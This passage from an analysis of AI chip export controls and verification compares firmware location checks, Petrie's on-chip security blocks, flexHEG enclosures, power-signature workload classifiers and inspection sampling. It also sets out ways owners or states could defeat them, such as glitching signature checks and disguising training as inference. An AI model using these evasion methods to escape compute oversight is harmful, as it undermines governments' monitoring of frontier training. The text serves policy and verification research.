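Supporters also say that a flawed check is better than what officials have now. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) said of advanced chips, "We have no idea where they go." Outsiders sometimes find out only because an operator was careless. In October 2026, the security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 GPUs on monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet at addresses in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava cautioned that the hardware might be elsewhere, with its traffic passing through China. A timed, signed reply from the chips could help to establish where they are.

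One estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in one year, and Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled GPUs make up about a third of China's AI computing power. Both are very hard to reconcile with Nvidia's response that smuggling was "a nonfactor". CNAS (2025) recommended software-based location checks partly because they would produce data on the scale of smuggling.

IAPS argues that "something is better than nothing" and gives the analogy of a spam filter, which people keep using although clever spammers get past it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly treats a check as worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. But spam filter users see the spam that gets through, whereas a regulator can't tell a well-forged location from a genuine one. The check may therefore be worse than nothing if officials relax other precautions because of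 it.

Some supporters want to relax export restrictions. CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification, Washington must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes other countries towards Chinese suppliers, or accept widespread smuggling. In November 2026, Commerce moved towards broader restrictions by requiring licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* reported. Replacing those licences with location checks would benefit honest buyers in the five countries, but a successful forgery would then do more harm than it does under the licences.

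Supporters disagree about whether chips with these features should be sold to China. Petrie suggested that manufacturers might adopt firmware licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls exclude, including those in China. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, also proposes market access in return for on-chip security, but excludes China and Russia because owners there might circumvent the security. A government that wanted to circumvent it could spread the cost of finding one firmware flaw over every affected chip in the country.

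## The case for new security circuits built into the chip

Some researchers see firmware as a stopgap because some chip owners can afford to search it for flaws. One of them, James Petrie, who designed a firmware licence in 2024, warned in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat firmware mechanisms at a single point of failure. One such point is the signature check at start-up. If the device has no protection against such attacks, a precisely timed disturbance of the power supply can make the check accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025).

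Petrie still regards firmware as the fastest option. CNAS likewise proposed starting with a firmware licence, then making devices tamper-evident, and then hardening later generations of chips to reduce the need for inspections. But for owners who will spend heavily to escape a rule, these researchers want purpose-built security circuits. One design scatters thousands of small locks across the chip, and another seals the chip in an enclosure with a separate processor.

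### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie calls his locks security blocks. Each does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right, and does it only while it has a valid allowance. Nobody can reliably send a "switch off" order to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Petrie's chip therefore stops by default, unless somebody keeps renewing its permission. Each block goes through the following cycle:

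1. The block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip gets power. It generates a 128-bit random number from electrical noise in its own circuits.
2. The chip passes the number to whoever authorises its use, such as a regulator, probably through the owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory has wired permanently into it, and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
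5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

The random number stops an owner from using a licence twice. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day, they would use about 36 trillion in five years, and the chance that a new number matched an old one would still be only about 1 in 10²⁵. The block also contains no secret worth stealing, unlike a chip with a device key, because its only key is public.

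The circuits are small. A compact signature checker takes about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, and the random number source can need as few as 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie treats this as a share of the chip's area, which assumes the blocks' transistors take up as much room as the chip's average transistor. Even if they took up three times as much, the blocks would occupy only about 1.5% of the chip.

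Petrie's estimate of the data leaving the chip, about 10 kilobytes per request, looks too low, because 10,000 random numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. That is still very little for a network, but he notes that operators of data centres without an internet connection may worry about secrets leaking out with the numbers.

Suppose an owner alters one of a chip's 10,000 blocks so that it works without a licence. The other 9,999 still stop when their allowances run out, and the missing work ruins the whole calculation, so the owner has to alter every block. If each alteration took a minute of machine time, a chip would take nearly a week. At $200 an hour, that would cost about $33,000, more than the $30,000 chip in the earlier example. Even if each alteration had a 99.99% chance of success, only 37% of chips would survive all 10,000. These inputs are invented, but they show how the design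 raises v, the cost of attacking each additional chip. Petrie proposes placing the security transistors right next to those that do useful work, which would make mistakes more likely.

This argument assumes that the owner has to defeat every block. Petrie says this in one passage, but elsewhere says an attacker would need to disable "the majority". The difference matters because chip makers already sell chips with faulty units switched off, and software works around the gaps. If blocks guarded units that software could avoid, an owner who defeated half of them might be able to use half the chip. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path data can take. He offers conceptual diagrams but no chip layout, so it is hard to judge how easily a designer could do this.

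Thousands of blocks help much less against a design error, because identical blocks share the same flaws. A trick that fooled one block without any physical work would probably fool them all. The cost of attacking each chip would then be close to zero, as it is with a firmware flaw or the theft of the regulator's signing key.

Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some could use different signature methods, including ones meant to withstand quantum computers. Others could count licences in fuses instead of relying on random numbers, although he notes that an attacker might disable the power source that writes the fuses. A third kind would use no cryptography and check each licence against 10,000 secret bits written at the factory. He estimates that after five years of monthly licences, an attacker making one guess a second would need about a year to guess a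 licence for one of these blocks. Mixing helps a great deal if the owner has to defeat every block, but if defeating a majority is enough, the owner might only need a flaw in the most common kind.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie's blocks can stop a chip, but in their basic form they can't report what it has been doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG that could do both. The original idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British government funder that commissioned the work.

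FlexHEG adds a small computer called the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything else. All data and instructions pass through it, so it can record, encrypt or block them. It could sign a certificate stating that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could also block a training run that exceeded the limit, if the rules required that. Guarantee processors on different chips would encrypt the traffic between them so that only approved chips could read it. This would let them enforce the kind of connection limit that O'Gara and colleagues discuss.

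The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor sit inside an enclosure. A conductive mesh in the wall changes its electrical properties if somebody cuts or drills it, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the machine is unplugged. When the sensors detect a breach, the enclosure erases the keys inside. It could also destroy the AI chip by discharging capacitors into it, blowing large numbers of fuses, or igniting a thin layer of material that burns very hot.

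AI chips are harder to cool inside a tamper-resistant enclosure than the small security processors that such enclosures usually protect. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues calculated in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) that a solid copper wall two centimetres thick would leave a 700-watt chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the box. Some newer Nvidia chips produce 1,200 watts, so designers may have to run cooling liquid through the wall without giving an attacker a way in.

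According to Petrie and Aarne, IBM and a company called Private Machines sell four devices with the highest American certification for resisting physical attack. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although attackers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, and say the cost of doing so per device is difficult to estimate. This uncertainty is a serious gap in the case for flexHEG, which relies on a high cost per device to stop a hostile state from unlocking its chips one after another. The enclosure is much more likely to work against a company that cheats in secret and expects inspectors.

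An enclosure around a whole server or rack would be quicker to design than one for each chip, but AI hardware often breaks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Because nobody would be allowed to open the enclosure for repairs, it would need spare chips inside. An owner who broke into it would also remove the protection from every chip it held.

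### Failure, repair and speed

The blocks have an advantage over the guarantee processor against physical attack. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure, but points out that the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective boundary. Petrie lists enclosures among the extra measures that could protect his blocks. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, with decisions made by majority vote. This would help if one had a hidden flaw, but would help less against an owner who was already inside the enclosure and could attack all three.

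FlexHEG is much easier to repair. Its guarantee processor accepts new firmware if enough authorised parties sign it. The processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed an update at set intervals, for example every three months, which would deal with the owner who never installs version 6. Petrie does not discuss repairing his blocks, but their circuits and public key are fixed at manufacture, so a flaw would last as long as the chip, as it does in a boot ROM. A regulator could change what owners must do to get a licence, but not how the blocks check the licence.

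FlexHEG probably slows the chip more. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 encrypting traffic with its ordinary computing circuits would lose about 0.5% of its computing power on the connection to the host, 3% on the fast links between GPUs and 11% on traffic to its own memory. Dedicated encryption circuits might do better. Ansari wrote a year later that the published literature had not addressed this overhead, apparently overlooking these estimates. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners might accept an extra overhead of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% to satisfy a regulation. The 11% would be too much for most owners, but flexHEG should avoid it because the memory is inside the enclosure.

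Petrie's blocks do little to slow the chip but could stop it when it should be running. Allowances reset to zero whenever the power goes off, so after a power cut a data centre would need new licences for every chip before it could resume work. Each block must also be very reliable because there are so many of them. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would have at least one block fail. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects ordinary chip-design methods to keep the risk low.

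### How much of the firmware problem remains

With Petrie's blocks, the licence check no longer depends on firmware. Firmware still collects the random numbers and delivers the licences, but an owner who took it over could only block the licences, which would stop the chip. This improves on the 2024 design, in which one vulnerable firmware release could defeat enforcement.

The blocks don't make reports of identity or location more trustworthy, because those reports still depend on the device key and firmware. They would suit Foster's licensing bill much better than the Chip Security Act, which is mainly about where chips are. A regulator could require proof of location before renewing a licence, but a smuggler who could forge that proof would still get the renewal.

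FlexHEG reduces the need to trust the AI chip maker's firmware, because the guarantee processor can treat the AI chip as a black box and check what goes in and out. However, the guarantee processor runs its own firmware. Petrie and Aarne's requirements for it include secure boot, rollback protection and defences against disturbances of the power supply, so it could fail in the same ways as the chips already on sale. The problem is smaller, though, because the processor can be small and simple, and its designers could publish the design for outsiders to inspect. The processor would also need some information from outside its own circuits. If it read the AI chip's memory over the server's internal connections, for example, a sophisticated owner might be able to fake the data.

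Owners might fear that forced updates would impose ever harsher rules, so some versions of the design would let any chip return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. Petrie and Aarne concede that if this fallback version had a flaw, nobody could patch it without the owner's cooperation. Owners would then have a right to return to flawed firmware, which rollback protection is meant to prevent.

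Both designs still depend on honest designers and an honest factory. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits to look for unauthorised changes. A separate guarantee processor is easier to audit than one hidden inside a proprietary chip, but thieves could divert AI chips before anyone fitted one. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues noted that the thieves could then use the chips unless the manufacturer had cryptographically paired each chip with its own guarantee processor, so that it would not run without it. Under a treaty, the countries being checked might also help to design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that one of them could steer the design towards a subtle weakness that it knew how to exploit.

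### Years until the hardware is common

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequately secure hardware. Ansari, citing the same research, adds another 4 years for it to become sufficiently widespread. Petrie and Aarne used a different method and reached a similar range, with 1–4 years to add the circuits to all leading chip designs and 2.7–3.9 years for the new generation to replace the old one in frontier AI work. The table shows what these estimates would mean if manufacturers began in January 2027.

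| Estimate | Years needed | New hardware predominates |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS for development, Ansari for roll-out | 5.5–8 | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |
| Petrie and Aarne, circuits integrated into new AI chips | 3.7–7.9 | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| Petrie and Aarne, parts or firmware added to existing machines, if this proves easy | 2–4 | Early 2029 to early 2031 |

These dates are for when new chips will provide more computing power than old ones, which will still work after that. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI finding that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, today's chips would provide only about 8% of the total after three years, even if none had been retired. An owner of 10,000 of them would still have 10,000 unrestricted chips. If growth slowed, today's chips would also remain important for longer.

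Only the most optimistic estimates put the new hardware in general use by December 2030, when the Chip Security Act's enhanced mechanisms could be due.

Both designs are at an early stage. In April 2026, Ansari rated them as needing research and development, a category for technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2024 that work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, though it was not meant to meet all of their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip through its power use, which reveals much less than monitoring all its traffic would.

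By one estimate, $10–100 million could pay for a working version of flexHEG with a tamper-evident enclosure. The same source's estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Even $100 million is only 2% of the lower estimate for the value of chips smuggled to China in 2024. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than getting chip makers to cooperate, since they control the designs and have little commercial reason to add restrictions. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department promise chip makers better access to export markets in return for developing the security features.

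Nobody can add Petrie's blocks to a finished chip, so there are fewer options for chips already sold. A data centre could replace its network cards with ones that act as guarantee processors, and put seals and cameras on its servers. Petrie and Aarne think such tamper-evident protection could be ready in one to three years. But installing it, like updating firmware, would need the owner's cooperation.

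## The case for checking chips from outside

Petrie's locks and the flexHEG enclosure depend on an honest designer and factory, and rival states may not agree on which ones to trust. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very large models. Some of the reports from Chinese data centres would come from chips designed by a Chinese company and running firmware signed by that company. A valid signature would show only that the company approved the firmware, possibly on its government's orders. Chinese officials would have the same worry about Nvidia.

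Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, plan for this case. They allow for chip designers, factories, cloud companies and users all working together to deceive the other side, and give six reasons to doubt that a chip's own security features would be good enough:

- Researchers with small budgets have defeated the hardware security of leading companies.
- Chip makers rarely invite outside experts to attack their products.
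- Better security often costs speed or delays a release.
- The other side may not trust the chip's designer or manufacturer.
- The owner controls the building and the software around the chip.
- Replacing chips with a hardware flaw could be very expensive. For four million H100s at $30,000 each, the cost would be $120 billion.

Most of the examples of broken security cited in favor of outside checks concern other products, such as phones and CPUs, so they are indirect evidence about AI chips. The argument about untrusted manufacturers is stronger because it would hold even if nobody had ever broken into an AI chip.

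Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also assume that the cheater is a well-funded state, and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against such an adversary. They expect most of the technology for verifying an agreement to need years of research, but think that letting inspectors into data centres could often make up for the missing technology.

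### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues would have each side declare its large computing clusters (thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months) and what it uses them for. The other side would then have to establish whether the chips did the declared work, whether that work followed the rules, whether the same chips also did undeclared work, and whether there are hidden chips elsewhere. A cheater would choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check.

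They propose six layers of evidence:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the code, data and models it used | The owner or the chip maker may defeat them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Nobody has a complete method for working out from the samples what the chips did |
| Physical sensors | Readings such as power draw, for comparison with the declared work | Imprecise, and analysing them requires computers that both sides trust |
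| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalties |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information obtained without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of their six layers, fully developed, could verify an agreement alone, and that the layers are "largely independent". Taps and sensors are less independent of each other than this suggests. Both would need trusted computers to analyse the data and enclosures that show tampering, so a flaw in either of these could undermine both layers.

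Employees are a more independent source, and programmes for hearing from them could start soon. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and a violation on that scale would be hard to hide from all of them. But a state could restrict the secret to a few people whom it watches closely. Automating AI research would also leave fewer people who could reveal it.

### Reading a chip's work from its power cable

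The current a chip draws depends on what it is computing. To train a language model, the chip processes a batch of examples, calculates how to correct the model, and then updates its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The chip probably spends much of the update waiting for memory, so the current dips. Inference, the use of a finished model, involves no updates.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could use such patterns to tell what a GPU was doing. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time, at ten million readings a second. The GPU also reports its own power use, but through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replay readings from a permitted job. To fake the probe's readings,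 the operator would have to change the current.

Of the 930 genuine recordings, 680 covered seventeen openly available models, each recorded ten times running inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. The other 250 covered the idle GPU and 24 kinds of computing unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings per second, so a much simpler instrument might be enough.

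Next they tested four ways an operator might disguise training as inference. They recorded each disguise ten times on each of the seventeen models, which gave 680 more recordings. The table shows how often the classifier still recognised training, as 95% ranges across the models.

| Disguise | Classifier trained on no disguises | Classifier trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting each update into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
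| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing decoy inference with updates to a small set of added parameters | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The small updates in the last disguise use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and take up only about 1% of each recording. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for a single deep dip in the current, which raised detection of this disguise to 98–100%. But they wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, and a state would develop its disguises in secret, so 48–88% is a better guide to how well the classifier would detect a new one.

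The disguises slowed training by 28–69% in the four models with reported figures, so a cheat would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. LoRA would also be of limited use for training a new model from scratch, because it changes only a small part of the model.

The experiment used one GPU, whereas frontier training uses thousands working together. Its "inference" recordings covered only part of what a chatbot does, because the models processed blocks of text without generating replies. Even if the 97% accuracy held up in a real data centre, one reading from each of 10,000 chips would misclassify about 300. Such readings are therefore more useful for choosing which chips to investigate than for accusing anyone.

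Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying work by its power use was "likely difficult" against a state trying to hide that work, though more feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code. The H200 results are more encouraging, but they come from two researchers trying four disguises, and a state could try much harder. Knowing that a chip is training also doesn't show how much training it has done. According to Baker and colleagues, chips run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of their maximum speed, so the same number of hours can produce very different amounts of work.

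### Timed tests and network taps

Another way to find hidden work is to give the chip a task and time its answer, which should come late if the chip is already busy. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, designed four such tests for cases where neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted. The tests don't depend on trusted firmware, on the protected areas of a processor used for confidential computing, or on the manufacturer's usage counters.

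One test has the GPU multiply large random matrices. Matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, so the test occupies the circuits that hidden training would need. Another test is a search puzzle that the GPU's many cores can work on at once. Harder puzzles take up more of the chip. A third is a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra chips can't speed it up. The last test checks whether data is in the GPU's fast memory or somewhere slower, so a hidden model that filled the fast memory should delay the answer.

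The tester sends each task with a fresh random value, so the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. The tester then checks whether the answer is correct and compares the average time over many rounds with a limit.

Monfared and colleagues call the results "heuristic indicators of usage", not proofs. An owner could pause the hidden work whenever a test arrived, although frequent tests at random times would slow that work. He could also run the test on an idle GPU of the same model instead of the busy one. To rule that out, the tester would need proof from a device key or a physical fingerprint like the one Tee and Happel propose. An honest owner would also have to pay for the considerable power the search puzzles use.

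Network taps would show more of what the chips are doing, but tapping every link between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. Links between servers are easier to tap but carry less of the traffic. At about 100 gigabytes a second, a tap on one of these links would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the samples are useless unless the owner shares the keys.

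Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting connections than in analysing traffic. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a link to the outside only fast enough for the text users send and receive. Inspectors with access to the building could enforce this without seeing any code. Like other connection limits, it would become less effective as training over slow links improves.

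### How many chips an inspector has to examine

Inspectors can count chips, check seals and install cameras, and they don't have to examine every chip to find tampering. If an owner has altered 5% of a large fleet, the chance that 59 randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A sample of 59 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The sample size needed is nearly the same for a fleet of 10,000 chips as for a million.

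More generally, if the owner has altered a share p of the chips and an inspector who examines an altered chip notices with probability d, the sample needed for a 95% chance of success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd)

| Share of chips altered | Sample if the inspector always notices | Sample if the inspector notices half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
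| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 5% is 5,000 chips, about the number Baker and colleagues would count as large-scale. Even if inspectors had to destroy the 59 sampled chips to examine them, the loss at $30,000 each would be $1.8 million, or 0.06% of the fleet's value. Sampling is much less effective against the attack O'Gara and colleagues describe, in which a few altered chips carry data between clusters. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips among 10,000, inspectors would have to examine about a quarter of the fleet.

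The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from a complete list and that the owner can't swap chips before the visit. Most importantly, it assumes that the alteration leaves a trace. An owner who used a firmware flaw might be able to reload the genuine version before inspectors arrive, and then even checking every chip wouldn't reveal the alteration. Inspectors would need a record from the time between visits, which taps and sensors are meant to provide.

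Ansari argues that hardware enforcement should aim for tamper evidence, because no chip will resist every attacker. Companies trying to avoid the cost of a licence would mostly attack the software, and existing protections could in principle stop them. Well-funded non-state groups could attack some chips physically. For both, the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rules.

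States with specialised laboratories can alter a chip's circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. To guard against these states, the hardware needs to retain evidence of tampering that inspectors can find by cutting chips open or comparing them with a registry. This approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material but can't physically prevent the diversion.

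Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody finds it in time. Training a large model takes a few months, so a state that faced one inspection a year could tamper with its chips, finish the model before the next inspection, and accept the consequences.

Ansari is more worried that a state could plant a backdoor when a chip is designed or manufactured. Every chip would then have it, so comparing chips with one another would reveal nothing. A very small sample could be enough if inspectors had a trustworthy design to compare it with, but they would also have to read the circuits. Baker and colleagues, like Petrie, suggest photographing the circuits of sampled chips, but perhaps only the part that handles security, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

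### Trusting the instruments and getting in

Taps and sensors may contain chips and firmware too, so they bring back part of the original problem. The owner may suspect that the devices will spy on or sabotage the machines, while the other side may suspect the owner of tampering with the devices. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design, inspect samples by taking them apart, and limit how much data each device can send out. Checking these devices is easier than checking a GPU, because designers can put security ahead of speed and fit the devices to existing machines. However, one device per chip would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be far cheaper but would give coarser readings.

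Inspectors also need permission to enter, which makes on-site visits poorly suited to catching smugglers. IAPS considers the visits effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports or cases where a location check finds something odd. Video inspections cost less, but an owner could stage them or fake the footage with AI. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which IAPS thinks would still leave the agency short of resources.

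A state that signs an agreement can negotiate terms for inspections. In nuclear arms control, the host country's staff accompany inspectors throughout their visits, which limits what the inspectors can see or take. If the state later turned inspectors away, the other parties would not know what it was hiding. But Baker and colleagues note that those parties could treat the refusal as a sign of a serious violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

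## The case that mandatory controls are themselves a security risk

Supporters of chip controls mostly worry about owners defeating them. Nvidia and its trade association warn that someone might take over a control and use it against law-abiding owners. Because a regulator's control would reach a great many machines through the same firmware and a few keys, anyone who captured it could reach those machines too.

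### Nvidia's objection

At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for Chinese data centres to comply with American export rules. The agency demanded documents about an alleged backdoor, a hidden way into the chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The agency said American AI experts had revealed that outsiders could track Nvidia's chips and shut them down. Nvidia denied the allegation, but customers had no good way to check, because the same secrecy that stops a regulator from confirming what a smuggler's chip is running also stops buyers from confirming that Nvidia has hidden nothing in their own chips.

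Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August with a post in English and Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that the post also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber called built-in controls of this kind "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single flaw can shut a system down, whereas a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, is a single point of failure. Governments and companies worked together to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in CPUs, but a mandated control would be a weakness that the manufacturer had to leave in place.

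The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The weakest of these objections is that the mechanisms may be infeasible. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology, according to Semafor reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), but Foster says the company privately told him the opposite. The objection that the mechanisms are untested is stronger, because the engineers who showed location checks working on an H100 were not trying to break them.

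The engineering argument is that a mandatory control has to work even when the chip's owner is the adversary. If a smuggler can't remove the control, neither can an honest owner who learns that criminals have taken it over. The control also has to accept commands from an outside party, which proves its authority with a signing key that the chip's firmware checks. Anyone who steals the key or finds a flaw in that firmware may gain the same authority over every chip of that design.

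A hostile state, like a smuggler, can spread the cost of an attack across many chips. The smuggler wants his own chips to keep running, but a state in a crisis might want its rival's chips to stop. If, hypothetically, the state spent $50 million finding a way to stop four million H100s, the attack would cost $12.50 per chip.

Attackers have already done something similar to other equipment. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, they entered the management network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's armed forces. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The modems accepted the commands because they came through the operator's own channel. Thousands of German wind turbines also lost remote monitoring.

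Reber's post lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain Nvidia GPUs. The Chip Security Act would cover only data-centre chips outside the United States, so this list overstates its reach. But the Act might still affect a German hospital that rents computing power from a local data centre, or an allied military.

### Where the Clipper comparison fits

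Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to keep a copy in escrow, split between two federal agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. The scheme was voluntary for private buyers, and the government abandoned it after a fierce backlash.

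Mandatory controls on AI chips resemble the Clipper chip in several ways. Clipper's escrowed keys would have been a valuable target for spies, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone that the US government could tap. Clipper's encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not check it, just as they can't fully check Nvidia's firmware today.

CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks need no new hardware, can't read a customer's data, and would operate in the open under company control. A firmware update needs no new hardware, but Petrie's security blocks and flexHEG do. The point about data matters most. A thief with Clipper's keys could have listened to private conversations, including recorded ones, but a stolen location key would reveal nothing about what the chip was computing. Company control is less reassuring, because customers would still have to trust firmware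 that they can't inspect.

Clipper's best-known technical failure also involved users rather than thieves. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while blocking the government's access, much as an owner-adversary would. Clipper is therefore better evidence that mandated controls may fail to constrain the people they target than that criminals will take control of them. The government abandoned the chip before many people used it, so nobody learned how well the agencies would have guarded the keys.

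### How much harm each control could do

The word "backdoor" covers controls that differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them.

| Control | What an attacker who captured it could do | Likely harm to a lawful owner |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a timing request | Learn the chip's rough location, or answer in its name from elsewhere | Suspicion of smuggling |
| Telemetry agent, a program that reports on each server | Read operating data for a whole fleet, and perhaps run code on the servers | Loss of business secrets, possibly a break-in |
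| Licence that can lapse | Block renewals | Chips stop as their allowances run out |
| Remote stop command | Send the command | All connected chips stop at once |

A timing reply is the least dangerous control. It would place a chip only to within about 50 miles, according to CAIS Action Fund. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that it would reveal nothing about what the customer is doing with the chip. But the code that answers requests has to read messages from outside, and a mistake in it could let an attacker in, which would be much more serious in firmware than in an ordinary program with few privileges. A list of every exported chip's location would also interest foreign spies, especially if it included military sites. The Act would let such sites stay off the network by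 using audits or company statements instead.

CAIS Action Fund tries to calm fears about location data by noting that companies already collect more sensitive information, such as power readings that could reveal when a customer is training a model. This is a fair defence of a location check that uses only a timed reply, but it counts against proving location with a telemetry agent, which collects those readings too. An agent also runs on every server and gets its updates from one supplier. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to a network-monitoring program from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Nvidia publishes its agent's source code, which would help customers notice such a change, although few are likely to read every update.

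With a licence, stealing the signing key does lawful owners little direct harm, because the thief can only issue more licences. To hurt them, he has to stop renewals from arriving, perhaps by attacking the office that issues them. Suppose each renewal adds L days to a chip's allowance, owners renew when r days are left, and the attack blocks renewals for D days. If renewal dates are evenly spread and D is larger than r, the share of chips that run out is

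(D − r)/L

up to a maximum of 100%. With 30-day licences that owners renew a week early, an attack lasting five days would stop no chips, and one lasting two weeks would stop about 23%. Longer licences would protect honest owners better, but they would also let a smuggled chip run for longer. Petrie's blocks, which lose their allowances in a power cut, are more exposed, because an attacker who caused one while blocking renewals could keep a whole data centre from restarting.

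Remote stop commands are the most dangerous control for lawful owners and the least useful to a regulator. Honest owners keep their chips connected, so an attacker with a stolen key could stop them immediately, while a smuggler can avoid the command by unplugging the network cable. This is the objectors' strongest argument, but Petrie's designs don't depend on such a command. One version of flexHEG carries a related risk because its enclosure could destroy the chip when its sensors detect a breach. If an attacker found a way to trigger that from outside, fixing the software would not restore the chips.

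### What supporters reply

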